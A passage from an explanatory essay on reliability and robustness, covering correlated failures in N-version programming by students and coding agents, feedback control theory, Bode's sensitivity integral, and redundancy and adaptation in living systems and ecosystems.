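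Now suppose that the same 1 per cent of inputs each cause only one version in ten to fail. Coincident failures are again 100 times as common as they would be if versions failed independently (0.0001 instead of 0.000001). This time the vote helps, because it fails on only 2.8 per cent of the hard inputs, which lowers the overall failure rate from 0.001 to 0.00028. Whether voting is worthwhile therefore depends on what share of the versions fail on each hard input, and a large excess of coincident failures is not enough to settle it.

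### Could different methods do better than independence?

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same pool of possible programs. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, each method can have its own difficulties, θA and θB, and then

rate at which both fail = (mean of θA)(mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

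Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would. For example, suppose the versions made by each method can fail on only 1 per cent of inputs, and the two sets of inputs don't overlap. Two versions made by different methods would then never fail together.

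Bishop reports a study of programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which researchers switched known faults on and off in pairs. Some pairs of faults coincided far more often than chance predicts, and others far less often. In the pairs that coincided least, one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so one program was always right when the other was wrong. However, these faults came from early versions of the programs, and nobody had planned this effect.

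It is hard to predict which differences between teams will lead them to find different parts of a problem difficult. In the experiments Bishop reviews, using different programming languages had little effect on how often versions shared faults. Many shared faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification that all the teams worked from. In a German experiment, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but these included 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

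### The same task, written by coding agents

Hiring 27 programmers to solve one problem is expensive, but AI models can write dozens of versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them write, run and correct programs. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Twelve produced no program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers in the 200-case screen. The remaining 48 ran on a million random inputs.

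Failures were again correlated. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected under independence. The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is much too big when the points form a long, flat triangle. With points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The specification is clear on this point, although Ron and colleagues found an ambiguity behind some smaller clusters of failures.

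On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a vote of three versions failed on 131. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. But most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the failures in the study. The other 47 versions averaged about 173. The median was zero failures for both single versions and trios, and 56 per cent of single versions had no failures, compared with 68 per cent of trios.

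The 1986 experiment makes an instructive comparison. The rates for independent trios below follow from the individual failure rates in each study:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Mean failures per million, one version | about 700 | 387 |
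| Mean failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The two teams drew their random inputs differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. Even so, the agents' programs were better than the students' individually but worse in groups of three, where voting improved the students' results 19-fold and the agents' only threefold.

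Coincidence counts don't show how many versions fail together, because they count an input once whether two versions fail on it or twenty. By this measure, the agents came closer to independence than the students, exceeding the independent prediction by a factor of less than four rather than ten. But in 1986 no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail. In 2026, 21 versions failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs among them, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, which is possible only if 16 of the versions had identical sets of failures. Those 16 versions, which included programs in all three languages, all failed on the same 419 inputs. About a quarter of all possible trios contain at least two of the 16, and those trios account for most of the failures that remained after voting.

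Besides sharing a specification, the agents use models that were trained on overlapping text and code, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible reason for shared errors. The task has also been public for 40 years. The experiment can't separate these influences, and it covers one problem, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks. They gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems and asked for solutions in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They excluded problems that were trivial or hopeless for the models, and programs that failed any of three basic tests.

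The main measure is the gain in reliability from voting, as a fraction of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. A program counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88, and voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. Those gains were only 0.43 and 0.44 of what independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, the fractions fell to 0.27 and 0.24.

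Mixing models made the biggest difference. Mixing languages helped somewhat, but varying the prompt hardly helped, even though one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions. The choice of models also mattered. Groups drawn from the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. However, no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 compared with 0.97 for the best pair.

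Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most made the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Counting distinct failure patterns would therefore overstate how differently the models approached the problem.

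This study left out the largest models of the time, and the stronger models it tested had more distinctive failures, so newer models might fail more independently. Contest problems should favour independence, since they are short and precisely specified. But the benchmark for independence treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, tests that vary in difficulty produce some shortfall from this benchmark even among programs that have nothing else in common.

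### Are correlated versions still worth having?

In 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton accepted that independently designed versions do not always fail independently, but pointed out that a vote among three ordinary versions still reduces failures a great deal. Hatton estimated that spending the same effort on one excellent version would reduce them less, and thought that the advantage of voting would grow as reliability targets rose.

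That last step holds only if voting helps more as the versions get better, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, found conflicting evidence on whether it does. They removed the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to more than 50-fold as the remaining programs became nearly perfect, which broadly fits Hatton's assumption. The NASA data showed the opposite trend. Voting gave only a twofold improvement under the conditions in which single versions were most reliable, failing about 4 times in 100,000, compared with a 64-fold improvement where they failed in 0.6 per cent of cases. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was meant to answer this question, but the NASA figures are enough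 to show that a developer can't assume voting will help more as versions improve.

Others have doubted that developing several versions is worth the money. The article *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports the computer scientist Lui Sha's conclusion that developers almost always get more reliability from a fixed budget by spending it on one version. Boeing used different processors in the 777 but decided against diverse software, because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers. Those conversations help catch mistakes in the requirements, which every version would otherwise inherit.

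The best-supported benefit of voting is protection against an unusually bad version. In both 1986 and 2026, one program caused about half of all the failures, and without the one in 1986, the students' 19-fold improvement would have been 11-fold. Littlewood and colleagues, in their 2001 survey, describe diversity as insurance against this. Testing can provide the same protection, perhaps more cheaply. The worst agent-written program failed on about 1 per cent of inputs, so it had roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 tests, but would have had only about a 3-in-100,000 chance of passing 1,000.

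Testing on that scale requires a way to check the answers, which the researchers had but most developers lack. Having several versions partly makes up for this, because when two disagree, at least one is wrong. Bishop reports that in a rerun of the reactor study, comparing versions before use uncovered 31 of 33 faults. Comparison misses errors that every version shares, but it can work even when most versions are wrong, as long as someone investigates each disagreement. Any two of the 16 agent-written programs with the same geometry mistake would outvote the third program in a trio. But if any of the 16 were compared with any of the 27 programs that never failed, the two would disagree on all 419 inputs.

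## How does feedback stabilise a system, and what does it cost?

Comparing two versions of a program can reveal an error, but someone still has to correct it. A negative feedback loop makes the correction automatically, because the measured error determines the next change in the output. The loop can therefore keep its output steady even if its parts vary a lot. But the output then depends heavily on the part that takes the measurement, and the loop can cause oscillations that would not occur without it.

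### Black's amplifier

In the 1920s, long-distance telephone lines in the United States needed amplifiers, whose vacuum tubes drifted. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (Khammash, 2016) quotes the Bell Labs engineer Harold Black, who recalled that somebody had to readjust the current every hour, day and night. In 1927 Black thought of feeding part of an amplifier's output back and subtracting it from the input. The idea so contradicted accepted theory that the patent took nine years.

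Let A be the amplifier's gain, the factor by which it multiplies its input, and let f be the fraction of the output fed back. If the incoming signal is u and the output is y, the amplifier receives u − fy, so

y = A(u − fy)

Collecting the terms in y gives y(1 + Af) = Au. The gain of the whole circuit is therefore

y/u = A/(1 + Af)

When Af is much larger than 1, this is close to 1/f, and A almost drops out:

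| | A | f | Gain of the circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.0 | |
| The amplifier loses half its gain | 5,000 | 0.01 | 98.0 | −1% |
| The feedback fraction rises by a tenth | 10,000 | 0.011 | 90.1 | −9% |

The loop has moved the sensitivity from the amplifier to the measuring part. This is worthwhile in electronics because, as Khammash explains, an amplifier's own gain can vary by orders of magnitude, while f depends only on two resistors, which are easy to make precisely and hardly change in use. However, the circuit loses gain, and now multiplies its input by 99 instead of 10,000.

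Feedback also reduces disturbances. It divides any unwanted voltage added to the output by 1 + Af, which is 101 here, and so removes 99 per cent of it. But an error in the measurement enters the loop at the same point as the input signal, so the output follows 99 per cent of that error too. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives the general rule as S + T = 1, where S is the share of a disturbance that remains and T is the share of the input signal that the output follows. A loop that removes nearly all of a disturbance must therefore rely almost completely on its sensor. The same would be true if a program graded a language model's answers and sent them back for correction, with the grader as the sensor.

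### Proportional, integral and derivative action

A controller can respond to the size of the error, to its accumulated total, or to how fast it is changing. Suppose a room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. If it is 0°C outside, holding the room at a set point of 20°C takes 2 kilowatts.

Proportional action makes the heater's power proportional to the present error. If the heater supplies 0.4 kilowatts per degree of error, the room settles at 16°C, where an error of 4 degrees produces 1.6 kilowatts, the same amount the room loses at that temperature. A stronger setting of 1.9 kilowatts per degree brings it to 19°C. No setting brings it to 20°C, because with no error there would be no heat. The owner could add a constant 2 kilowatts to hold the room at 20°C, but that works only until the weather changes. If the temperature outside fell to −10°C,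 the room would settle half a degree too cold even at the stronger setting.

Integral action adds up the error over time and sets the power according to the total. As long as the room is even slightly below 20°C, the total grows and the heater's power increases. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at 20°C. The total then sets the heater to exactly 2 kilowatts, or 3 kilowatts if it is −10°C outside, even though the controller doesn't measure the outdoor temperature.

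Csete and Doyle point out that integral feedback is both necessary and sufficient for holding an output exactly on target despite a constant disturbance of any size. A heater keeping a room at exactly 20°C must deliver more power in cold weather than in mild weather, although the error is zero in both cases. A controller that responds only to the present error can't vary the power in this way. It needs a component that accumulates past errors and holds its output steady when the error is zero. Power stations use integral control to regulate frequency and voltage, a form of it manages congestion on the internet, and bacteria appear to use it when they swim towards food.

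The accumulated total can also cause trouble. It may still be too large when the room reaches 20°C, so the room overshoots. If the thermometer sticks at 19°C, the total keeps growing until the heater is at full power. And if the thermometer reads one degree low, integral action will hold the room at exactly 21°C.

Derivative action responds to the rate at which the error is changing. If the room is warming quickly, it cuts the power before the temperature reaches the set point, which reduces overshoot. It does nothing about a steady error, and it exaggerates noise in the sensor. A flicker of 0.1 degrees between readings one second apart looks like warming at 6 degrees a minute. Engineers often combine all three, with e as the error and K₁, K₂ and K₃ as adjustable strengths:

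power = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

The best feedback strength depends on what the loop is for. Frank (2019) describes a conflict between following a changing environment and holding a set point in *Evolutionary design of regulatory control*. An organism that adjusts quickly can keep up with real changes, but disturbances it should ignore also throw it off more easily.

### How delay turns correction into oscillation

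Every loop takes some time to measure and act. Let x be the gap between output and set point, and suppose that at each step the loop subtracts a fraction k of the gap it measured d steps earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Now let a disturbance push x from 0 to 1, and set k = 1, so that the loop tries to correct the whole measured gap at every step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
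|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay of one step | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Delay of two steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

One correction is enough if there is no delay. With a delay of two steps, the gap has closed by step 3, but the loop still uses old measurements and keeps correcting in the same direction. By the time the overshoot appears in the measurements, it is larger than the original disturbance.

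With no delay the equation becomes x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t), and the gap shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2. With a delay, the limit is the value of k at which a swing neither grows nor dies away. Substituting such a swing into the equation gives k = 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), with the angle in radians, and a swing that repeats every 4d + 2 steps:

| Delay (d) | Largest k without overshoot | Limit of stability | Period of the swing at the limit |
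|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 steps |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.15 | 42 steps |

A loop with slow measurements must therefore correct gently, which leaves disturbances in place for longer. Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, note that delay would do little harm if nothing were uncertain, because a controller could plan all its actions in advance and wouldn't need feedback. In practice, there is always some uncertainty. They describe how the nervous system responds to painful stimuli through thick, fast nerve fibres that make the hand pull away and thin, slow ones that bring more detailed information about the source of the pain.

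### Suppressing some disturbances amplifies others

Feedback can make things worse even when the loop is stable. Suppose a machine fills bottles, and after each bottle an operator adjusts it by the full error in that bottle. If the machine is set 5 millilitres too high, the first adjustment cures the problem. But each adjustment also subtracts whatever disturbed the last bottle, so

error in this bottle = this bottle's disturbance − last bottle's disturbance

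The operator's adjustments cancel a constant disturbance, but one that alternates between +5 and −5 millilitres produces errors of 10 millilitres. If the disturbances vary randomly and independently from bottle to bottle, the adjustments double the variance of the errors, and the operator would do better to leave the machine alone. If the disturbances swing regularly, the adjustments shrink swings with a period longer than six bottles and enlarge those with a shorter period.

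Hendrik Bode, another Bell Labs engineer, found the general law behind this trade-off. Let S(ω) be the factor by which a loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. A value below 1 means that feedback suppresses the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that feedback amplifies it. Bode's sensitivity integral is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must be equal. This form of the law holds under several conditions:

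- The system is linear, which means that doubling its input doubles its output, and its properties don't change over time.
- It has one input and one output.
- At high frequencies, the gain around the loop falls at least as fast as 1/ω².
- The loop is stable, and so are the parts inside it when nothing connects the output back to the input.

If a part is unstable on its own, the right-hand side changes from zero to π times the sum of the rates at which the unstable motions grow, so there is more amplification than suppression. Grauer notes that others have extended the integral to loops with delays and to systems with several inputs and outputs. The bottle machine works in steps, but an equivalent law holds for it exactly.

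For example, suppose a loop reduces disturbances tenfold over a band of frequencies one unit wide. The area is ln 10, or about 2.3. To balance it, the loop could double disturbances over a band 3.3 units wide, or amplify them by 10 per cent over a band 24 units wide. The second choice looks nearly harmless, and some theorists have argued that a designer can always spread the amplification over a wide enough band that it does not matter.

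*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), a lecture by the control engineer Gunter Stein, explains why spreading the amplification thinly usually fails. The loop would have to behave as designed over a wide range of frequencies. Real equipment does so only up to a limit, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Above that limit, parts bend, computers lag and models stop being accurate, so nearly all the amplification has to fit below it. Stein suggests calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it.

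Balancing a stick on a hand shows how severe the limit can be. An upright stick of length L falls away from vertical at a growth rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. If a person can control movements up to about two cycles per second, as Stein assumes, the integral implies that a person balancing a one-metre stick must amplify disturbances at least 2.2-fold at some frequency in that range. For a ten-centimetre stick the figure is about 12, and even a small slip is then likely to bring it down. Doyle and Csete (2005), in *Motifs, Control, and Stability*, note that length makes little difference when the stick hangs down. They also note that nobody can keep a stick upright while watching only the end in the hand, which shows that the position of the sensor matters as well as its accuracy.

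The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. It was unstable without its computers, and several design teams argued for years about why none of them could meet the usual safety margins. Stein said later that a quick calculation with Bode's integral would have settled the argument at the start. Grauer rechecked this with detailed models of the aircraft under its normal digital controls:

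| Growth rate of the instability (per second) | Greatest amplification | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 49° |
| 2.9 | 1.8 | 45° |
| 5.1 | 2.7 | 35° |

Grauer disagrees with Stein about what set the X-29's available bandwidth, but the models show the same pattern. The phase margin is the extra lag that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, and the usual requirement is 45 degrees. The X-29 flew only because officials relaxed this requirement for a research aircraft. More recently, NASA and Lockheed Martin had similar difficulty with the X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft, and engineers worked out lower requirements for it.

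Bode's integral limits what a controller can do with a given system, but a designer may be able to change the system. The X-29 would have been much easier to control with ordinary wings. Khammash gives the example of cars, which nearly all steer with their front wheels. A car with rear-wheel steering initially moves slightly the wrong way when the driver turns the wheel, which makes it hard to control at speed, however good the driver is.

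Living cells are not linear, so the integral doesn't apply to them exactly, but experiments have found similar weaknesses. Khammash describes a study in which researchers exposed yeast to salt. The cells coped well with a steady rise in concentration, but their growth almost stopped when the salt came and went at one particular frequency.

### Are optimised systems always fragile?

John Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson extended this idea beyond feedback loops, arguing that systems optimised for expected hazards are robust to those hazards but highly sensitive to unexpected ones. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) calls such systems "robust yet fragile". Alderson and Doyle argue that most of the complexity in advanced technology and in living things exists to provide robustness, though it can also add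 weaknesses, as the controller did in the Lego vehicle.

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrate the argument with a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each square is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, that tree and every tree connected to it burn. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. With random planting, the yield peaks when trees cover about 60 per cent of the grid. Above that density, most trees belong to one huge cluster, which a single spark can destroy.

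Carlson and Doyle planted trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most, given that sparks were more common in some places. The yield rose above 90 per cent. The trees formed compact patches separated by firebreaks, and the patches were small where sparks were common and large where they were rare.

One stray tree in this forest's firebreaks lets a fire through to the next patch. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, they often hit the large patches that the design left exposed. A randomly planted forest burns more on average, but a stray tree or a change in where sparks land makes little difference to it. Carlson and Doyle suggest planting fewer trees, which gives up some yield but leaves extra gaps to contain fires the design didn't anticipate.

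The model isn't meant to represent any particular system. It proves that optimising can create this kind of fragility, and examples including power grids, the internet and Ariane 5 make the pattern plausible elsewhere, but they don't show how common it is. The support is firmer for glycolysis, the process by which cells break down sugar. *Glycolytic oscillations and limits on robust efficiency* derives a trade-off between robustness and efficiency in a simple model of this process, and finds that oscillation is an inevitable side effect.

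Kitano (2010), in *Violations of robustness trade-offs*, replied that such trade-offs may apply only when a system is already well optimised. A poorly tuned system may be able to gain robustness in one respect without losing it in another. In the delayed loop, for example, with a delay of one step and k = 0.9, x swings back and forth and the swings shrink by only about 5 per cent per step. Reducing k to 0.25 makes x settle much faster and also removes the overshoot, so there is no trade-off. Near k = 0.25 there is one, because a slightly larger k closes the gap sooner but overshoots a little.

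Kitano's argument doesn't contradict Bode's integral, which holds for both well-tuned and badly tuned feedback loops. A badly tuned loop can amplify disturbances at frequencies where they are common, and retuning can move the amplification to frequencies where they are rare. The integral stays the same, but the system performs better. It remains uncertain how close real systems are to the point where improving one aspect of performance worsens another.

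The evidence from biology is mixed on whether robustness requires trade-offs. Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Multifunctionality and Robustness Trade-Offs in Model Genetic Circuits*, found that model gene circuits with several functions could generally become more robust in one function without becoming less robust in another. *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* reports that some living yeast strains with better performance were less robust, but warns against generalising from these correlations. An engineer who finds a trade-off should therefore check whether the system is badly tuned before accepting the loss.

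### Requisite variety

A well-tuned loop with a fast, accurate sensor can still fail if it has too few ways to respond. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, stated this as the law of requisite variety in 1956. A regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. The simplest case has three disturbances and three responses:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
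|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | On target | Too low | Too high |
| Disturbance 2 | Too high | On target | Too low |
| Disturbance 3 | Too low | Too high | On target |

A regulator with all three responses can always stay on target. Without response C, it will miss whenever disturbance 3 occurs, whether it chooses A or B. Likewise, if twelve disturbances each need their own response and the regulator has only four, it can be on target for at most four of them. The law sets only the minimum number of responses, and a regulator that has enough may still choose the wrong response.

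A feedback system needs separate responses only for disturbances that require different corrections. Flight computers can correct a raised nose without identifying the cause, because the same movement of the tail surfaces may correct for a gust, a shift in the cargo or a change in engine thrust. Designers can also reduce the number of responses needed by keeping disturbances out, for example by insulating a heated room.

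Correcting an error without identifying its cause becomes a weakness when different causes need opposite treatments. A patient's blood pressure may be low because of bleeding or because the heart is failing. Giving fluid usually helps in the first case and can be dangerous in the second. A controller that measured only blood pressure would treat both patients the same way, even if it had the right drug for each, because it could not tell them apart.

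## How do living things combine redundancy with feedback?

Living things often use feedback to bring spare parts into action. When yeast loses one of a pair of duplicate genes, for example, it often makes more of the other gene's protein. *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* credits this finding to Kafri and colleagues.

Feedback can help a duplicate gene compensate when the other copy is lost. Some proteins reduce the activity of the genes that encode them. In Khammash's model of such a gene, a 10 per cent change in the production rate changes the amount of protein by only about 2 per cent. Suppose two identical genes make the protein and a mutation destroys one of them. Without feedback, the amount of protein falls by half. If the protein represses both genes as strongly as in Khammash's model, it falls by only about 14 per cent, because the surviving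 gene becomes more active as the protein grows scarce. The drawback, as in Black's amplifier, is that the output now depends heavily on the feedback, in this case on how steeply the repression increases with the protein's concentration.

### Duplicate genes and degeneracy

Duplicate genes are the closest biological equivalent to the identical spare parts engineers use. Degeneracy is a different kind of backup, in which structurally different parts can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that it occurs at every level of biological organization.

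Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, give an example from the crab, which grinds food with teeth inside its stomach. Two different nerve circuits can drive the teeth, and they produce the same output in normal conditions. Experimenters found that the circuits behaved differently under one disturbance but alike under another, whereas identical circuits would have behaved alike under both. Paclet and Duprat conclude that nobody can establish degeneracy by observing a system in a single set of conditions, however many ways of doing the job they count.

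Duplicates can become degenerate as they evolve. *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness* (Hickman and Rusche, 2007) examines two yeast proteins, Hst1p and Sir2p, whose genes are duplicates. Both switch off other genes, but normally different ones. Hst1p helps keep a group of spore-forming genes inactive. When Hickman and Rusche deleted the gene for Hst1p, the spore-forming genes became only slightly active, partly because Sir2p took over, although it plays no part in controlling them while Hst1p is present.

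*The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* explains that two new copies of a gene are fully redundant for only a short time in evolution. A mutation that disables one copy does no harm while the other works, so natural selection doesn't remove the mutation, and most duplicates disappear. Those that last have usually divided the original job between them or taken on new ones.

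### What happens when a gene is missing

Biologists measure this kind of protection by disabling, or "knocking out", genes one at a time. According to *Power provides protection*, only about a fifth of yeast genes are essential for growth, and disabling about two fifths has no detectable effect in standard laboratory conditions. Duplicate genes only partly explain why a cell can lose so many. Some genes that seem unnecessary may also be essential in other conditions, such as on a different food, so the figures probably overstate how many genes a cell can spare.

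In mice, early analyses suggested that duplicate genes gave almost no protection, since genes with a duplicate were about as likely to be essential as genes without one. *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness* (Su, Wang and Gu, 2014) re-examined the data and found a strong effect that depended on the age of the duplication. The collection of mouse knock-outs contained too many ancient duplicates, which may have hidden this effect in the earlier analyses.

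Alternative chemical routes provide protection too. *Biological robustness* (Whitacre, 2012) describes a computer model of 736 metabolic reactions in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Researchers removed 48 central reactions one at a time, and only seven proved essential for growth. The model's predictions agreed with experiments in 86 per cent of cases.

All these tests remove one part and leave the rest intact, so they measure protection against chance damage. A cell that passes could still die from a poison that disables both members of a pair.

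### How a bacterium returns to its resting behaviour

*E. coli* also provides the best-studied case of feedback in a cell. It swims in runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it detects changes over time. If the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, the bacterium tumbles less often and keeps going, a behavior called chemotaxis.

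A bacterium tumbles less when the concentration of an attractant rises, then returns to its original tumbling rate over several minutes, even though the extra attractant is still there. If tumbling depended only on the present concentration, a bacterium in rich surroundings would almost stop tumbling and could not respond to a further rise. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* reports that this adaptation works across a 100,000-fold range of concentrations.

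The receptors that detect the attractant can be active or inactive, and active ones cause tumbling. Two things affect how many are active:

1. Attractant binds to receptors and makes them less active within moments, so the bacterium tumbles less.
2. Small chemical tags called methyl groups make receptors more active. One enzyme, CheR, attaches them and another, CheB, removes them. This happens slowly, and it restores the activity that the attractant suppressed.

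The puzzle was how the tags could make up for the attractant exactly. Earlier models managed it only if the amounts of the enzymes and the speeds of the reactions had just the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. In its simplest form, CheR attaches tags at a constant rate R, and CheB removes them only from active receptors. If m is the number of tags and y is the activity of the receptors, then

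rate of change of m = R − By/(K + y)

where B is the fastest rate at which CheB can work and K is the activity at which it reaches half that rate. The number of tags stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

y = KR/(B − R)

The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in this formula, so the resting activity is the same at every concentration. If R = 1, B = 3 and K = 1, the resting activity is 0.5. If a burst of attractant then cuts the activity to 0.25, CheB removes tags at a rate of only 0.6 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1, so tags build up and the activity rises back to 0.5. With R = 1.5, the resting activity would be 1, but the system would still return to it exactly.

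This is integral control, the method that holds a heated room exactly at its set point. Like the heater's running total, the tags accumulate the difference between the present activity and its resting value. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model guarantees integral control.

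Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller model by changing its parameters at random. When they doubled or halved every one, more than 80 per cent of the altered models still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. They predicted that real bacteria would also keep adapting precisely, but that their adaptation time and resting tumbling rate would vary.

Uri Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, checked this in 1999 with bacteria whose level of CheR they could set. They added a large dose of attractant and filmed the cells. The precision below is the tumbling rate of undisturbed cells divided by that of cells that had adapted, so 1 is perfect:

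| CheR, compared with normal | Time to adapt (minutes) | Resting tumbles per second | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 times | 22 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 times | 9 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 3.3 times | 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 times | 1 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The time to adapt changed more than twentyfold and the tumbling rate more than threefold. The precision varied around 1 with no trend, even when the team raised CheR to about 50 times its normal level. They also tested a mutant that lacked a second feedback loop, through which active receptors make CheB work faster. Many biologists had thought that loop produced exact adaptation, but the mutant still adapted.

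Whitacre lists chemotaxis as robust to changes in its parameters but strongly sensitive to changes in its structure. Bacteria with no CheR, for example, neither tumbled nor adapted. Adaptation may also be less perfect in nature than in the formula, which assumes that CheR always works at its maximum rate. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that coming close might be good enough for a cell.

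### Can an ecosystem have too many species?

In the 1950s many ecologists thought that ecosystems with more species were more stable, partly because a predator with several kinds of prey can survive the loss of one. In 1972 Robert May showed mathematically that having more species could make an ecosystem less stable.

May's model has S species, each of which would return to its normal population at a rate of 1 after a small disturbance if the others left it alone. Each species affects any other with probability C. The effects are random, as likely to be helpful as harmful, and σ is their typical strength (their standard deviation). For large S, the ecosystem is almost certainly stable if

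σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. Roughly speaking, each species feels the effects of about SC others. Helpful and harmful effects partly cancel, so their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number, to about σ√(SC). Once that exceeds 1, it overwhelms each species' own tendency to recover.

With σ = 0.3 and C = 0.1, an ecosystem is stable only up to 111 species. It scores 0.95 with 100 species and 1.34 with 200.

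The main reply is that real ecosystems aren't wired at random. In 2012 Stefano Allesina and Si Tang worked out how the limit changes when interactions come in particular kinds of pairs. With the same σ and C, and strengths drawn from a bell curve, their results give:

| How species interact | Largest stable number of species |
|---|---|
| At random | 111 |
| Every interacting pair is a predator and its prey | about 840 |
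| Every interacting pair helps each other or harms each other | 41 |

A predator and its prey form a negative feedback loop, because more prey support more predators, which then eat more prey. Two competitors form a positive feedback loop, because when one gains, the other declines, which lets the first gain more. The 200 species that were unstable when they interacted at random would therefore be stable as predators and prey, but competition and mutual help would make even 50 species unstable.

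De Domenico (2025) goes further in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, saying that simple random networks cannot be both diverse and stable. That is too strong, since May's condition allows 4,000 species if σ is only 0.05. But the table above fits De Domenico's broader argument that living systems depend on networks with much more structure than random ones.

The answer also depends on what has to stay stable. In David Tilman's experimental grasslands in Minnesota, total plant growth varied less from year to year in plots with more species, while the populations of individual species varied slightly more. A farmer who wants a reliable hay crop and a conservationist who wants to save one rare flower could therefore disagree about whether diversity had stabilised the same field.

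### Why protected parts decay

A backup or feedback loop that works well can make the parts it protects less reliable over time. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, calls this the paradox of robustness. When a system corrects the errors of its parts, a bad part does less harm, so natural selection does less to remove it.

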